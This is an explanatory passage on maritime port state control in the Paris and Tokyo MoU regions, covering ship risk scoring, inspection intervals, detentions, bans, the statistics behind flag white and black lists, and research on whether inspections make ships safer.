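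The rules allow a member to miss 5 per cent of the high-risk ships it is supposed to inspect and 10 per cent of the others. It may also postpone an inspection by up to 15 days, or pass the ship to another Paris port that agrees to inspect it. These allowances make the commitment easier to meet in a busy week, when there may be too few officers for the ships in port.

### The ship risk profile

A ship's risk profile is the score that places it in a risk class. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* lists the current Paris points, which are the same as those in the 2018 text. A ship with five or more points is high risk. To be low risk, a ship must meet every condition in the right-hand column of the table. All other ships are standard risk.

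| Criterion | Points towards high risk | Condition for low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ship type | 2 for a chemical, gas or oil tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | None |
| Age | 1 if older than 12 years | None |
| Flag state | 2 if on the blacklist as medium to high, high or very high risk; 1 if on it as medium risk | On the white list, and audited under IMO's scheme |
| Recognised organisation | 1 if its performance is low or very low | High performance and EU recognition (in the 2018 text, recognition by at least one Paris member) |
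| Company | 2 if its performance is low or very low | High performance |
| Deficiencies in the past 36 months | None | At least one inspection, with no more than five deficiencies in any inspection |
| Detentions in the past 36 months | 1 if there were two or more | No detentions |

The white list and blacklist rank flags by their ships' detentions over three years. A ship can have at most nine risk points. Its own record accounts for only one, while its flag, surveyor and company account for up to five, so a ship can be rated high risk without ever having been detained. Officers have to choose which ships to visit before they go aboard, and many ships have too short a record to judge them by, though this may seem unfair to a careful owner.

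The points for ship type do not closely follow detention rates. General cargo ships get none, yet 6.8 per cent of their Paris inspections in 2025 ended in detention, and they accounted for 283 of the region's 688 detentions. Gas carriers get two points, although their detention rate was 1.4 per cent. The points probably also reflect how much harm an accident could do, since a leaking tanker or a burning ferry can cause a disaster even if such ships are usually in good condition. The drawback is that an old general cargo ship needs a bad flag and a bad company, or a similar combination, to reach five points.

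The criteria may change. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament* (2023) proposed adding environmental criteria, but the Danish authority's current list has none.

#### How the company gets its rating

The company in the profile is the one responsible for running the ship under the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which requires written procedures for safe operation and maintenance. This may be a hired manager rather than the owner. THETIS rates the company on the inspections of its whole fleet over the past 36 months.

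The system adds up the deficiencies, counting five points for a failure of the company's safety management and one for any other deficiency, and divides the total by the number of inspections. It then compares the result with the regional average, treating it as above or below average only if the difference is more than two points. It does the same with the detention rate, using a margin of two percentage points. A company that is above average on both measures has "very low" performance, one that is above average on only one measure has "low" performance, and one that is below average on both has "high" performance. All other companies are "medium", including those with no inspections.

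On the 2025 figures, the regional average is about 3.7 deficiency points per inspection. A company would need fewer than 1.7 points to count as below average, and a safety management deficiency in every third inspection would alone bring it close to that limit. The average detention rate is about 4 per cent, so a company needs a rate below 2 per cent. A small company with fewer than 50 inspections in three years therefore loses its "high" rating after a single detention, and all its ships lose their low-risk status. A large company can keep its rating after one detention. However, a new company can earn the rating with one clean inspection.

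#### The audit of the flag state

A low-risk ship must also have a flag state that has gone through IMO's Member State Audit Scheme. Auditors from other governments visit the country and check whether it has put the shipping treaties into national law, supervises the surveyors who work for it, and investigates accidents. They also assess how it performs as a port state and a coastal state. The audits were voluntary until they became compulsory in 2016.

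The audit standard is the IMO Instruments Implementation Code (III Code). EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3100* (2024), which covers a companion directive on flag states' duties, lists SOLAS, MARPOL, STCW and the load lines convention among the treaties that refer to the code.

The Paris MoU requires flag states to be audited but doesn't require a good result. Under the 2018 text, the flag state only has to confirm in writing that there is a final audit report and, where needed, a plan to correct any failings. All 40 flags on the white list in the Paris MoU's report for 2025 meet this requirement, so it no longer affects which ships get longer intervals between inspections. The audits may still have helped governments run their registers better.

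Small registers face a different obstacle, because the Paris memorandum does not list a flag whose ships have had fewer than 30 inspections in three years. A ship whose flag is not on the white list cannot be low risk. Switzerland has had an IMO audit, but Paris officers inspected only three Swiss ships in 2025. A Swiss ship therefore remains at standard risk or above, however well its owner maintains it.

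Tokyo's requirement for flags is less clear. An older Tokyo MOU page listed white-list status and an IMO audit, while the current version of Tokyo MOU's *New Inspection Regime (NIR)* lists only "High performance".

### How often and how thoroughly officers inspect

A ship's risk class determines the period in which its next routine inspection falls. The Paris figures below come from the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*. In both regions, the time runs from the ship's last inspection there.

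| Risk class | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5–6 months | 2–4 months |
| Standard | 10–12 months | 5–8 months |
| Low | 24–36 months | 9–18 months |

When the period begins, the ship has Priority II and officers may inspect it. If the period ends without an inspection, the ship moves to Priority I and the next port must inspect it. Over six years of regular calls in Europe, a high-risk ship would have about 12 routine inspections, compared with two or three for a low-risk ship.

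Some events override the timetable. In the Paris region, officers must inspect a ship if it has collided with something or run aground on its way to port, if someone accuses it of illegal pollution, or if its classification society has withdrawn its approval for safety reasons since the last inspection. They must also inspect any ship they can't identify in the database. They may inspect after a complaint from a crew member, a warning from a harbour pilot or a report of problems with the cargo. The interval before the next routine inspection restarts after any of these additional inspections.

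The risk class also affects how much the officers examine. A standard-risk or low-risk ship normally gets an initial inspection, in which an officer checks its certificates and walks through the bridge, cabins, decks and engine room. If the officer finds clear grounds for concern, a more detailed inspection follows. A high-risk ship always gets an expanded inspection, which covers 14 areas, including the hull, fire safety, lifesaving appliances and living conditions. Tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old also get an expanded inspection, whatever their risk class.

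Each autumn, the two regions usually add a campaign on one subject to their normal inspections. The campaign from September to November 2025 covered ballast water. Tokyo officers included its questions in 6,930 inspections and detained 30 ships as a direct result. They recorded about three times as many ballast water deficiencies in 2025 as in 2024, and in the Paris region the number rose from 965 to 1,591. Officers were looking harder, and ships' ballast systems probably did not get that much worse in a year, so a rise in recorded deficiencies is weak evidence that ships' condition has declined.

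### Scoring two ships

A hypothetical bulk carrier was built in 2004 and is registered in Vanuatu, a flag that Paris classes as medium to high risk. Its recognised organisation has medium performance, its company has low performance, and Paris officers have detained it once in the past three years. The ship gets two points for its type, one for its age, two for its flag and two for its company. Its recognised organisation and single detention add nothing. With seven points, the ship is high risk and must expect an expanded inspection every five or six months.

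The owner could register it in Panama, which is on the white list. That would lower the score by two points to five, which is still high risk. If the owner also hired a company with medium performance, the score would fall to three and the ship would become standard risk. It would still get an expanded inspection because it is an old bulk carrier, but only every 10 to 12 months. The detention would keep it out of the low-risk class for 36 months.

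Another example is a container ship built in 2024 and registered in Singapore. Its recognised organisation and its company both have high performance, and its only Paris inspection found two deficiencies. It has no points and meets all the conditions for low risk, so its next routine inspection is due two to three years after the last. Before that first inspection, it was standard risk despite having no points, and it would have stayed standard risk if the officer had found six deficiencies instead of two.

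Tokyo scores ships differently. When it introduced its system in 2014, it set the threshold for high risk at four points, gave container ships two points for their type, and added a point for each inspection in the past three years with more than five deficiencies. The container ship would still be well below the threshold if its Asian record was as good as its European one. If Tokyo also rated the bulk carrier's company as low, the ship would get five points from its type, age and company alone, so it would still be high risk under a new flag.

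### Inspections in 2025

Inspectors in the Paris region carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, or about 45 a day. The number has fallen every year since 2022, when it was 17,307. Before the pandemic, it was about 17,900 a year. In 2025, inspectors found at least one deficiency in 9,879 inspections, or 60 per cent.

The Tokyo members' 35,546 inspections covered 19,980 individual ships, or roughly 66 per cent of the about 30,046 that called at ports in the region. The other 10,000 were not necessarily overdue for inspection, since a low-risk ship can go up to 18 months without one. The share was also 66 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and around 70 per cent before the pandemic. The members carried out about 3,500 more inspections than in 2024, but these either kept pace with a growing number of ships or went to ships that had already been inspected.

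| Risk class in the Tokyo region, 2025 | Inspections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 14,516 | 40.8% |
| Standard | 16,207 | 45.6% |
| Low | 4,751 | 13.4% |
| Unknown | 72 | 0.2% |

These figures count inspections, not ships. High-risk ships make up less than 41 per cent of the fleet because each can be inspected several times a year. For example, ten high-risk ships inspected four times each would account for as many inspections as 40 low-risk ships inspected once each.

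## What do detention, a ban or a place on the blacklist do to a ship and its flag?

Most inspections end with a list of repairs or no faults. In 2025, the Paris MoU recorded 688 detentions in 16,474 inspections (4.18 per cent), and its members issued 19 bans. The Tokyo MOU recorded 1,255 detentions in 35,546 inspections (3.53 per cent). A detention costs the owner money immediately and stays on record for three years, counting against the ship, the company that runs it and the flag state.

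### From the finding to the release

Suppose a Bahamian bulk carrier calls at Antwerp, and a Belgian officer finds that the engine-room fire-extinguishing system does not work. Faults in fixed fire-extinguishing systems were the most common serious deficiency in the Tokyo region in 2025, with 215 cases, followed by safety management failures, with 200.

The officer must judge whether the faults, singly or together, endanger the ship, the people aboard or the marine environment. IMO's guidance gives a non-exhaustive list of grounds for detention. The officer can also let the ship sail on terms agreed with the flag state or the recognised organisation, which does not count as a detention. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Port State Control Detentions* (2026), a notice to owners of Bahamian ships, therefore advises a master who disagrees to talk to the officer first and call the authority for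 help.

If the officer detains the ship, the master receives an inspection report and a detention notice. The company must immediately tell the Bahamian authority, the recognised organisation that issued the affected certificate, and the one that certified the company's safety management. Normally, it must also invite the ship's recognised organisation aboard to help clear the deficiencies.

Repairing a faulty fire system may not be enough to get a detained ship released. Port authorities often also demand an outside audit of the ship's safety management before release, which the flag state can't waive. If the ship is registered in the Bahamas, that country may add its own inspection. If the ship was detained for unpaid wages, the company has to pay the crew everything it owes before the ship leaves, and then send the port authority proof of later payments.

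The flag state then applies its own penalties. The company has 30 days to explain to the Bahamian authority what caused the deficiencies and how it will prevent them from recurring. A second detention within 24 months brings fuller audits of the ship and the company, and closer monitoring of the ship. After a third, the authority reviews whether the ship may stay on the register. It may ask the owner to leave, or it may strike the ship off itself. Only detentions that the authority considers justified count towards these steps.

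If no one in the port can do the repair, the Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* (2020) lets the ship sail to the nearest suitable yard that can start work, normally within seven days. The flag state or its recognised organisation must approve the voyage, and the company must show a repair contract or an order for the equipment. The ship must normally travel without cargo. Before it leaves, the officer should confirm that the destination port will accept it and report its arrival.

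### What a day in detention costs

The owner pays for the repairs. According to *Port Detentions Threaten Ageing Fleets*, many countries also charge the owner for the detention and keep the ship until the owner pays or provides security. Meanwhile the ship is off hire, so the charterer stops paying for it.

RightShip's *What Delays Can Really Cost Charterers* (2025) estimates that charterers lost more than 12,540 days and 188 million dollars to detentions in 2024, or about 15,000 dollars a day. RightShip sells ship vetting to charterers, so it benefits when they worry about delays. The daily figure is plausible, though, because Survitec, a supplier of safety equipment, puts low-end charter rates at 10,000 to 18,000 dollars a day.

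In June 2024 the *Ability*, a Panamanian ship, spent 19 days in detention, according to a monthly list from the Paris MoU (2024). At RightShip's rate of 15,000 dollars a day, the lost time would have cost 285,000 dollars, before repairs. The *Artey*, on the same list, was released after four days, which would have cost 60,000 dollars. Survitec warns, in a report by the trade outlet IBJ (2026), that the cost of even the shortest detention can quickly reach six figures. At RightShip's rate, lost time alone would take a week to reach 100,000 dollars, so a shorter detention would cost that much only if it also led to expensive repairs or a missed contract.

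The cost of a delay depends on what the ship could have earned and has little to do with how dangerous the fault was. A day in port costs the owner of a modern gas carrier far more than the owner of an old cargo ship on a poorly paid route. Detention is therefore a weaker penalty for some of the owners who most need deterring.

### Appealing against a detention

An owner can usually appeal to a court or a higher authority in the port state. The deadline is two days in Cyprus, 14 in Belgium and 60 in China. In Canada the owner's representative has 30 days to ask for a review, and a senior official may then confirm, cancel or change the order, according to the Paris MoU (2023).

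An appeal does not suspend the detention, so it rarely gets a ship to sea any sooner. Most owners will fix the fault first and contest the detention later. If the appeal succeeds, the port state removes the detention from the regional database, where it could otherwise count towards a ban and lower the ratings of the company and the flag. In some countries, winning also helps the owner claim compensation.

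An owner who does not use the national procedure can complain to the flag state or the recognised organisation, which may ask the port state to reconsider. If that fails, the Paris MoU's *Detention review panel procedure* gives the flag state or organisation 120 days from the ship's release to request a review. The secretariat and four uninvolved maritime authorities then examine the papers and give an opinion within 30 days. The Tokyo MOU's *Appeal procedures* set up a similar panel of three authorities. In both regions the port state may ignore the panel's opinion, and under the Tokyo rules an owner cannot use the opinion to claim compensation.

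### When a detention leads to a ban

A detention ends when the owner fixes the ship, but a ban can keep a repaired ship out of every port in the Paris region for months or years. Ships are usually banned after a third detention within a set period. Until now that rule has applied only to ships whose flags were on the black or grey list. The amended EU directive (Council of the European Union, 2024) extends it to ships whose flags are on the white list, by July 2027 at the latest.

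| What the ship did | Minimum ban under the amended directive |
|---|---|
| Third detention in 36 months (flag on the low list) or in 24 months (flag on the medium or high list) | 3 months |
| Second ban for repeated detentions | 12 months |
| Any further detention after a second ban | 24 months, then permanent unless the ship meets strict conditions |
| Sailed in breach of a detention order, or failed to call at the agreed repair yard | 12 months |

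The port state tells the master about the coming ban at the third detention, and the ban takes effect when the ship leaves port. Changing flag at that point does not help, because the flag at the time of the latest detention decides which rule applies. Earlier detentions also still count. If officers detain a ship under a medium-list flag in September 2027, March 2028 and September 2028, it gets a three-month ban. If it returns and they detain it again in March 2029, its fourth detention within 24 months, the second ban lasts a year.

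To end a third ban, the ship needs a flag on the high list, certificates from an EU-recognised organisation, and a company with a high rating. A ship that does not meet these conditions after 24 months loses access permanently. A ship with a flag on the medium or low list is also permanently excluded if it is detained again after a third ban. A ship with a high-list flag may get another 24 months instead if an EU-recognised organisation issued its certificates.

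The one-year minimum ban for sailing in breach of a detention order or failing to go to the repair yard is new. Under the 2020 procedure, a company could ask for the ban to end as soon as it could prove that the ship met the rules. Owners therefore had a reason to risk a ban, since they might save money by skipping an expensive yard and repairing the ship somewhere cheaper.

To end any ban, the company must apply to the country that imposed it, with a statement that the ship meets every applicable convention. The flag state must issue this statement itself rather than leave it to a recognised organisation. The classification society must also confirm the ship's condition after a visit. Officers then inspect the ship again at the company's expense, and the ban continues if they are not satisfied. A port may still admit a banned ship in an emergency, to prevent pollution or for repairs.

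Bans are rare. The Paris members issued 45 from 2023 to 2025: 33 for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to go to the repair yard and one for sailing in breach of a detention order. The yearly number rose from 11 to 15 and then 19, after what the Paris MoU (2026) describes as several years of relatively low figures. Panamanian ships received seven of the 45 bans and Cameroonian ships six, although officers inspected Panamanian ships about 40 times as often as Cameroonian ones.

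### How Paris and Tokyo grade flag states

The Paris MoU publishes its white, grey and black lists each year, based on inspections and detentions from the previous three years. It uses a formula to test whether a flag's record differs from a fixed detention rate of 7 per cent by more than chance would easily explain. A simple ranking by detention rate would be unfair to small flags, because one unlucky inspection could change their rate a great deal.

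For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are:

Black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

White limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

p is 0.07, so Np is the number of detentions the flag would have at a rate of exactly 7 per cent. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number would typically differ from Np by chance. Multiplying it by z = 1.645 sets each limit so that a flag with a true rate of 7 per cent would cross it only about 5 per cent of the time. The 0.5 is a small correction for detentions being whole numbers. A flag above the black limit goes on the blacklist, one below the white limit goes on the white list, and the rest are grey.

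Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025. A detention rate of 7 per cent would have meant 401.2 detentions. The standard deviation is 19.3, and multiplying it by 1.645 and adding 0.5 gives a margin of 32.3. The limits are therefore 433 and 369. Panama had 338 detentions, which is below the lower limit, so it is on the white list.

Cameroon had 138 inspections, which gives 9.7 expected detentions and a margin of 5.4. Its black limit is 15, and it had 44 detentions.

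| Flag, 2023–2025 | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | White limit | Black limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 368.9 | 433.4 | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | 8.6 | 22.0 | Grey |
| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | 0 | 5.0 | Grey |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | 17.4 | 34.6 | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4.2 | 15.1 | Black |

Tunisia has a higher detention rate than Saint Kitts and Nevis but a better grade, because it had far fewer inspections. A flag with a true detention rate of 7 per cent would have five or more detentions in 31 inspections about 6 per cent of the time, so bad luck could explain Tunisia's record. One more detention would have put Tunisia on the blacklist. A flag with that same true rate would have 42 or more detentions in 372 inspections well under 1 per cent of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for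 the record of Saint Kitts and Nevis.

Having few inspections can also count against a flag. South Korea's detention rate is lower than Panama's, but it is on the grey list because nine detentions in 219 inspections are just too many to show that its true rate is below 7 per cent. One fewer detention would have put it on the white list. A large register can qualify for the white list with a rate of up to about 6.4 per cent, while a flag with 100 inspections can have no more than two detentions.

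The fixed rate of 7 per cent matters more than the statistics. The Paris MoU describes flags beyond the limits as significantly better or worse than average, but the formula compares them with 7 per cent, and the region's actual detention rate is only about 4 per cent. A place on the white list therefore shows that a flag is clearly better than a lenient standard. Panama has an above-average detention rate and is still on the white list, along with 39 of the 69 flags graded. If the committee kept the formula but lowered the fixed rate to 4 per cent, Panama's limit for the blacklist would be 254 detentions, and its 338 detentions would put it on that list.

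The Tokyo MOU uses the same formula with the same values, but calls its lists high, medium and low performance. For 2023 to 2025, 32 flags are on the high list, 19 on the medium list and 15 on the low list.

### The excess factor

Cameroon and Saint Kitts and Nevis are both on the blacklist, although Cameroon's detention rate is almost three times as high. The excess factor measures how far a flag is from the limits. A flag exactly at the black limit has a factor of 1. The calculation then raises p from 7 per cent to 10, 13 and so on, and adds one point for each new limit that the flag still exceeds.

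Cameroon's 44 detentions exceed the limit of 43.4 when p is 25 per cent, but not the limit of 47.8 when p is 28 per cent. The factor starts at 1 when p is 7 per cent and rises by 1 with each of the six increases to 25 per cent, which gives 7. Cameroon's total is about 0.14 of the way from the 25 per cent limit to the next one, so its factor is 7.14. Saint Kitts and Nevis exceeds the limit at 7 per cent but not at 10, and its factor is 1.59.

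Black-listed flags with factors from 1 to 2 are medium risk, those from 2 to 3 medium to high, those from 3 to 4 high, and those above 4 very high. Cameroon, Tanzania and the Comoros are very high risk on the current list. Grey flags have factors between 0 and 1, and nearly all white flags are below zero. The Cayman Islands, with no detentions in 299 inspections, has the best factor, at −1.95.

### From the list back to the ship

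A place on the blacklist raises the risk score of every ship under that flag. Even a well-kept ship then faces an inspection about once a year instead of every two or three years, and some other ships under the flag get expanded inspections twice a year.

Expanded inspections cover more of the ship, so they probably find faults that a brief visit would miss. That makes it somewhat harder for a flag to leave the blacklist than it was to stay off it. More inspections alone do not raise a flag's detention rate, because the number of inspections rises along with the number of detentions.

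Losing good owners can do a flag more damage. For example, a register's well-kept ships might have 250 inspections and five detentions in three years, while its bad ships have 100 inspections and 17 detentions. Together they have 22 detentions in 350 inspections, or 6.3 per cent, which puts the flag on the grey list. Owners of most of the good ships then move to a white-listed flag to get fewer inspections. Their ships accounted for 200 of the inspections and four of the detentions, so the register is left with 18 detentions in 150 inspections, or 12 per cent. The blacklist limit for 150 inspections is 16 detentions, so the flag is blacklisted even though no ship has become worse.

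The register could instead have improved its rating by striking off the bad ships. Five detentions in 250 inspections would have put it on the white list. It would have lost the fees from those ships, but could have used the better rating to attract better owners. In its notice, the Bahamian authority reminds companies that they benefit from the country's place near the top of the white lists, and its rule on third detentions helps to protect that place. A register that competes mainly on low cost may prefer to keep the fees.

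Owners of bad ships also change flags. The Tokyo MOU publishes a monthly list of ships with three or more detentions in the previous 12 months. The 2025 lists included 52 ships, 20 of them under more than one flag. The *Marsa Neptune*, for example, was listed under both Liberia and Saint Kitts and Nevis. A register that accepts such ships takes on the risk that they will be detained again.

### Lists of surveyors and companies

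Both regions also grade recognised organisations. They use the same formula but set p at 2 per cent, because they count only detentions for which officers hold the organisation responsible. Officers may do so, for example, when its surveyor has recently passed a badly corroded hull. An organisation needs at least 60 inspections in three years to receive a grade.

In the Paris region, Lloyd's Register had 25 such detentions in 11,729 inspections and a high rating, while the Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273 and a low rating. In the Tokyo region, Cosmos Marine Bureau performed worst, with 22 in 431. An owner who chooses a lenient surveyor may face extra inspections, because the surveyor's low rating counts against the ship in its risk profile.

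The grades depend on officers' decisions about who was at fault. Rust develops slowly, so an officer can fairly blame a surveyor who passed the hull a month ago, but a pump may break the day after a careful survey. The grades can also fail to identify a poor organisation whose clients' ships rarely visit the region.

The newest lists, which the Tokyo MOU tried out in 2025 and has published every quarter since 1 January 2026, name high-performing and under-performing companies. They close a gap in the flag lists. A manager with a poor record can move a ship to a better flag within days, but the company rating covers the manager's whole fleet and still applies after the move. The owner can still avoid a poor rating by hiring another manager or setting up a new company.

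### What charterers and insurers do with the results

Many charterers have their own vetting teams, and others buy assessments from firms such as RightShip. If charterers reject a ship because of its detentions or its flag's grade, the owner loses business long after the detention has ended. *Port Detentions Threaten Ageing Fleets* warns that a detention may raise a ship's insurance premiums and make the ship harder to charter.

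The size of these effects is uncertain. The companies that describe them often sell vetting or safety services, and they give no figures for how much a detention changes a premium or a freight rate. The effects probably also vary a good deal between trades. An oil company that fears a spill has reason to reject a questionable tanker, while a trader shipping cheap bulk cargo may accept the risk for a lower freight rate.

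### New calculation methods from 2027

The new methods for grading flags and recognised organisations start in July 2027 under the Paris MoU and in January 2028 under the Tokyo MoU. The Paris lists will also become high, medium and low performance lists when its new method starts. These lists normally expire on 30 June, but the Paris MoU has extended the current ones to 6 July 2027, the deadline for EU countries to adopt the amended directive.

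The directive also requires the European Commission to write into EU law the Paris criteria for flags and companies, which the committee agreed in 2019. It adds pollution-related deficiencies to a ship's risk profile, so a leaking oil filter could affect how often officers inspect the ship even without a detention.

Neither memorandum's annual report for 2025 gives the new formulas. Large registers with detention rates between 4 and 7 per cent, such as Panama and Liberia, have the most to lose if the committees choose stricter formulas.

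## Has port state control made ships safer and flags stricter?

Port inspections probably make ships safer. Ships tend to have fewer faults at their next inspection, and there is some evidence that inspections prevent the worst accidents. The size of the effect is uncertain, mainly because officers do not choose ships at random.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose 1,000 ships call at a region's ports in a year, and officers inspect the 100 that look worst. Without inspection, six of those 100 would have a serious accident. Repairs prevent two of these accidents, so four still happen. The other 900 ships have nine accidents. The accident rate is 4 per cent for inspected ships and 1 per cent for the rest. Inspections prevented a third of the accidents among the ships officers visited, but anyone who compared only the two rates would conclude that inspections cause accidents.

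Researchers can get around this by comparing a ship with itself over time, or by comparing inspected ships with uninspected ones of the same age, type and flag. Neither method is perfect, because a ship's condition can change for reasons other than inspection, and owners of similar ships may maintain them very differently.

### Faults at the next inspection

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, compared successive inspections of the same ships. They analysed 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001, using Poisson models, a standard statistical method for counts such as the number of deficiencies on a ship. Across 874 repeat inspections, ships had 63 per cent fewer reported deficiencies than at their previous inspection.

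Some of this fall might have happened without any inspection. A ship that has four faults on average may have seven on a bad day and two on a good one. If officers are more likely to return to a ship after a bad result, the next result will usually be better even if the owner changes nothing. The comparison also leaves out ships that never came back, and some of their owners may have moved them to other ports to avoid paying for repairs. Still, 63 per cent is a large drop, and officers order owners to fix the faults they find, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

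*Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) used 42,000 records from 18 Indian Ocean countries to study how the kinds of deficiency changed between successive inspections. It credits port inspections with a major role in the fall in accidents over the previous decade. The timing is consistent with that, but satellite navigation and double hulls spread in roughly the same years and may also have contributed.

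### Accidents and what they cost

Few ships have a serious accident in any year, so a study of accidents needs far more data than a study of faults. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with accident records from three sources. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no event change with one factor while the other recorded factors stay the same. They could measure an effect of inspections on very serious casualties, a category that covers deaths, severe pollution and the total loss of a ship, but not on lesser accidents.

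There are at least two possible reasons for that difference. Owners can hardly hide a sinking but may not report a minor grounding, so the records of small accidents are worse. Many small accidents also come from navigation errors in crowded waters, and repairing a defect such as a broken fire pump does not prevent those errors.

Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011), in *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, estimated how much money inspections save by preventing accidents. They matched more than half a million arrivals by five types of ship with the insured values of the hull and machinery, the cargo, and liability for pollution and other damage. By their estimate, a port inspection saves $70,000 to $190,000 on average. The median saving is lower, at $20,000 to $45,000, because a minority of inspections save a great deal. Savings were larger for older and bigger ships,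 and for ships with no clearly identified flag or classification society. An inspection usually takes one or two officers less than a day, so even the median saving would easily cover the cost of their time.

Data on arrivals include ships that officers did not board, so researchers can compare the estimated risk for similar ships with and without an inspection. But an officer on the quay can see rust that no database records. If officers use such signs to choose ships, the ships they inspect are in worse condition than the data suggest, and the comparison will underestimate the benefit of inspection. It will also miss deterrence, because an owner who repairs a ship when an inspection is likely makes it safer even if no officer comes aboard.

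### Do officers pick the right ships?

Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) studied over 400,000 ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007, along with accidents and inspections by ports and industry. They concluded that authorities could prevent considerably more harm by giving accident risk more explicit weight when choosing which ships to inspect.

Their data predate the risk profiles that Paris introduced in 2011 and Tokyo in 2014, but those profiles may not have solved the problem. Heij and Knapp (2019), in *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents*, found a very low correlation between a ship's probability of detention and its probability of a serious incident. They recommend using both past incidents and past detentions to choose which ships to inspect. The Paris profile counts detentions several times but gives no points for past accidents.

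The correlation may be low partly because port state control works. If repairs after a detention prevent accidents, the ships most likely to be detained will have fewer accidents than they would have had without the repairs. Even so, a flag's detention rate is a poor guide to how often its ships sink or run aground.

Much of the newer research is about predicting which ships will have deficiencies. Machine learning does this better than older statistical models, which could help officers plan inspections. But these predictions don't measure how much an inspection improves a ship.

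### Two rules on oil from tankers

Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist, largely avoided the selection problem by comparing two MARPOL rules that dealt with the same pollution in the same industry over the same period.

After unloading, a tanker used to fill some of its cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out others. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or some 400 tons on an average tanker, stuck to the tanks and mixed with the water. The captain pumped this mixture into the sea before reaching the next port because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) describes the two ways governments tried to stop this.

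Under one rule, a tanker within 50 miles of the coast could release only water that left no visible trace of oil. Further out, it could release up to 60 litres of oil per mile and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole voyage, or about 7 tons for a tanker that carried 100,000 tons. Aircraft or naval patrols had to catch a ship in the act of breaking the coastal or per-mile limit, and only the flag state could prosecute a ship for breaking the per-mile limit. Inspectors in oil-exporting countries could check the limit for the whole voyage, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil, but they had little reason to do so because the oil usually washed up in some other country.

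The other rule required large tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, a system that washed the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, or both, depending on when the ships were built. An inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had this equipment, and the port state could detain a ship that lacked it.

Tankers widely broke the discharge limits, but almost all of them had the required equipment. On cost alone, one would expect the opposite. Separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. However, much of that saving went to the owner of the oil, who often did not own the ship.

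Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) explains the difference by how the two rules worked. Inspectors could easily see that a tank was missing, and owners believed their ships would be detained and could not afford it. Governments could rely on surveys that already took place. The equipment rule also prevented violations, because an owner who wanted to break it had to find a shipyard willing to build an illegal tanker and a surveyor willing to certify it. Port inspection was only one of several checks, so the comparison does not show how much it achieved alone.

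The equipment also did not end deliberate pollution, because crews can bypass a filter once the inspector has left. In the early 2000s the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cited an estimate that ships still illegally discharged more than eight times as much oil each year as the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled.

Port inspection works best on things that are still there when the ship arrives and are hard to change after it leaves, such as the hull, the tanks and the lifeboats. Officers can also test a crew's skill by asking for a fire drill. They cannot see what the crew did at sea, so they have to rely on the crew's own records, which may be false. A log of working hours, for example, may show ten hours of rest a day when the crew had less. American prosecutors have made use of this weakness by charging owners over false oil record books. According to TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, these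 cases grew out of earlier ones about discharges in American waters.

### Detention rates before and after 2011

The Paris members changed how they choose ships to inspect in January 2011, so researchers can compare the years before and after. Yang, Yang and Teixeira's *Comparative Analysis of the Impact of New Inspection Regime on Port State* found that the average detention rate fell from 4.68 per cent in 2005–2010 to 3.59 per cent in 2011–2018. It concludes that the new system led owners to spend more on maintenance.

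The yearly rates support that conclusion less strongly. The table's figures up to 2013 come from Yang and colleagues, and the later ones from the Paris MoU.

| Year | Inspections in the Paris region that ended in detention |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 4.67% |
| 2007 | 5.46% |
| 2009 | 4.38% |
| 2010 | 3.28% |
| 2011 | 3.61% |
| 2013 | 3.78% |
| 2017 | 3.89% |
| 2019 | 2.99% |
| 2022 | 4.27% |
| 2025 | 4.18% |

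The rate fell by more than two percentage points between 2007 and 2010, before the new system started, and then rose slightly. Yang and colleagues suggest that some owners anticipated the change and moved their worst ships to other parts of the world in 2010. If so, part of Europe's improvement left other regions with worse ships. The financial crisis may also have lowered the rate, because owners scrapped many old ships after freight rates collapsed in 2008.

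However, the new system directs more of the inspections at bad ships, so the detention rate should have gone up if the ships had stayed the same, and it was about the same in 2018 as in 2010. The system also made inspections more efficient, because it reached about the same detention rate with fewer inspections per ship. The average inspected ship had 1.63 inspections a year in 2010 and 1.17 in 2018.

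Yang and colleagues expected the rate to keep falling or at least stay at its 2018 level, but it has been close to or above 4 per cent every year since 2022. The Paris MoU calls this significantly higher than before the pandemic. That is true compared with 2018 and 2019, but the rate was almost 3.9 per cent in 2016 and 2017. Deficiencies per inspection have risen more clearly, from 2.2 in 2018 to 3.1 in 2025.

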